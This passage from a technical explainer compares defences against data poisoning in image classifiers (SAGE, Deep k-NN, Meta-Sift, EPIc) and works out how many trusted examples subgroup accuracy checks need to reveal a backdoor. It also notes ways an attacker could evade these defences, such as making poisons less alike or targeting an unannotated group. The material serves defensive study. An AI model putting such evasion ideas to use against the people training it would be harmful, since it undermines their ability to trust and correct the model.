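where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity to checked image $j$, $p_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. The developer removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose $\tau$ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons, 0.8 to two clean images and 0.2 to the other 18. The result is 0.79, so the image goes.

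The table compares defences against gradient matching with a pixel limit of 16 and 500 poisons among 50,000 images. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Meta-Sift ranks the images by how likely they are to be clean, and the researchers discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked images.

| Defence | Success rate | Images removed | Poisons among them | Accuracy |
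|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 | 0 | 94.86% |
| *SAGE* | 5% | 897 | 480 | 89.86% |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 225 | 39 | 90.07% |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 1,000 | 51 | 89.52% |
| EPIc | 5% | 20,174 | 60 | 87.94% |

*SAGE* found nearly all the poisons and discarded few clean images. Its success rate is no better than EPIc's, but EPIc dropped about 40 per cent of the training set. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is one trial.

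Deep k-NN removed less than half a per cent of the images, yet accuracy fell by almost five points. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the defended models were probably also trained differently in some other way. That difference may also have weakened the attack. Only 60 of the images EPIc dropped were poisons, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 200, yet the attack still nearly always failed. Those 60 may have been the poisons the attack depended on, as EPIc's designers would expect. Retraining after removing random images would distinguish between the two explanations, but the published results include no such comparison.

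Finding the first two poisons could also take a lot of work. According to *SAGE*, 48 professional annotators in an earlier study missed over 86 per cent of the poisoned images that had altered pixels but correct labels. If 1 per cent of the images are poisoned, an inspector who recognises 14 per cent of those has to look at about 1,400 images to find two. A slower forensic examination that missed nothing would need about 200.

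All the attacks in this table targeted a single image. The closest *SAGE* comes to testing a group attack is with backdoors, which have to work on thousands of images containing a trigger. The defence was less effective against these, reducing one backdoor's success rate from 91 to 13 per cent and another's from 94 to 46. *SAGE* also notes that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that two known ones would reveal little about the others, and leaves this for future work.

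### Checking accuracy group by group

A developer who cannot find the poisons can still look for their effect. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes inputs with a backdoor's trigger as a subpopulation that the attacker constructs, and notes that accuracy on ordinary validation data may fall little or not at all. Members of a natural group, by contrast, may already be in the validation data, so measuring accuracy separately for each group can reveal the attack. Jagielski and colleagues suggest this human check as a way around their impossibility theorem.

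The number of examples this takes depends on how many groups the developer checks. Suppose a model normally classifies 90 per cent of a group correctly, and he wants at least a 90 per cent chance of noticing a fall to 70. If he checks one group, he might accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If he checks 100 groups with that risk for each, he should expect about five false alarms, so he has to lower the risk for each group to 0.05 per cent. The binomial distribution gives these minimum numbers:

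| | One group | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples per group | 33 | 76 |
| Errors that raise the alarm | 7 or more | 18 or more |
| Expected errors without an attack | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Expected errors after a 20-point fall | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Risk of a false alarm in each group | 4.2% | 0.04% |

Checking 100 groups takes 7,600 trusted examples if each group has 76. The CIFAR-10 test set, with about 100 images per cluster, would be large enough for most clusters. The most damaged UTKFace group, with about 35 test images, would be too small. A developer who collects examples at random needs about 76,000 to get 76 from a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data.

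The calculation also assumes that the defender knows the model's normal accuracy on the group, which he could get from a model trained before the attack. If every version of the model was trained on poisoned data, he cannot tell whether a group with 70 per cent accuracy has been attacked or is simply hard to classify.

The developer also has to guess which group the attacker chose. If he measures accuracy on all stop signs, but the attack affects only an old design that makes up a fifth of them, a 20-point fall on the old signs lowers overall stop-sign accuracy by only 4 points. To notice that fall, from 90 to 86 per cent, he needs about 550 examples, instead of the 33 he would need to notice the 20-point fall on the old signs alone. This is true even if he checks no other group.

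Testing every group is rarely practical. With 20 yes-or-no annotations, there are 9,920 groups defined by up to three of them, and many would have too few members to test. An attacker who uses ClusterMatch may also choose a group that no annotation describes. The developer could form clusters with his own network, but they might only partly overlap with the attacker's, which would again dilute the fall in accuracy. If the target is one particular stop sign, the validation data may contain no pictures of it.

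How easily a developer can find the poison after an alarm depends on the kind of poison. With mislabelled poisons at a rate of 1, half of the group's training examples have the wrong label, so a developer who inspects ten of them at random will almost certainly find one. The same check would not find clean-label poisons, because the altered images are in the attacker's class, among the speed-limit signs, where every label is correct.
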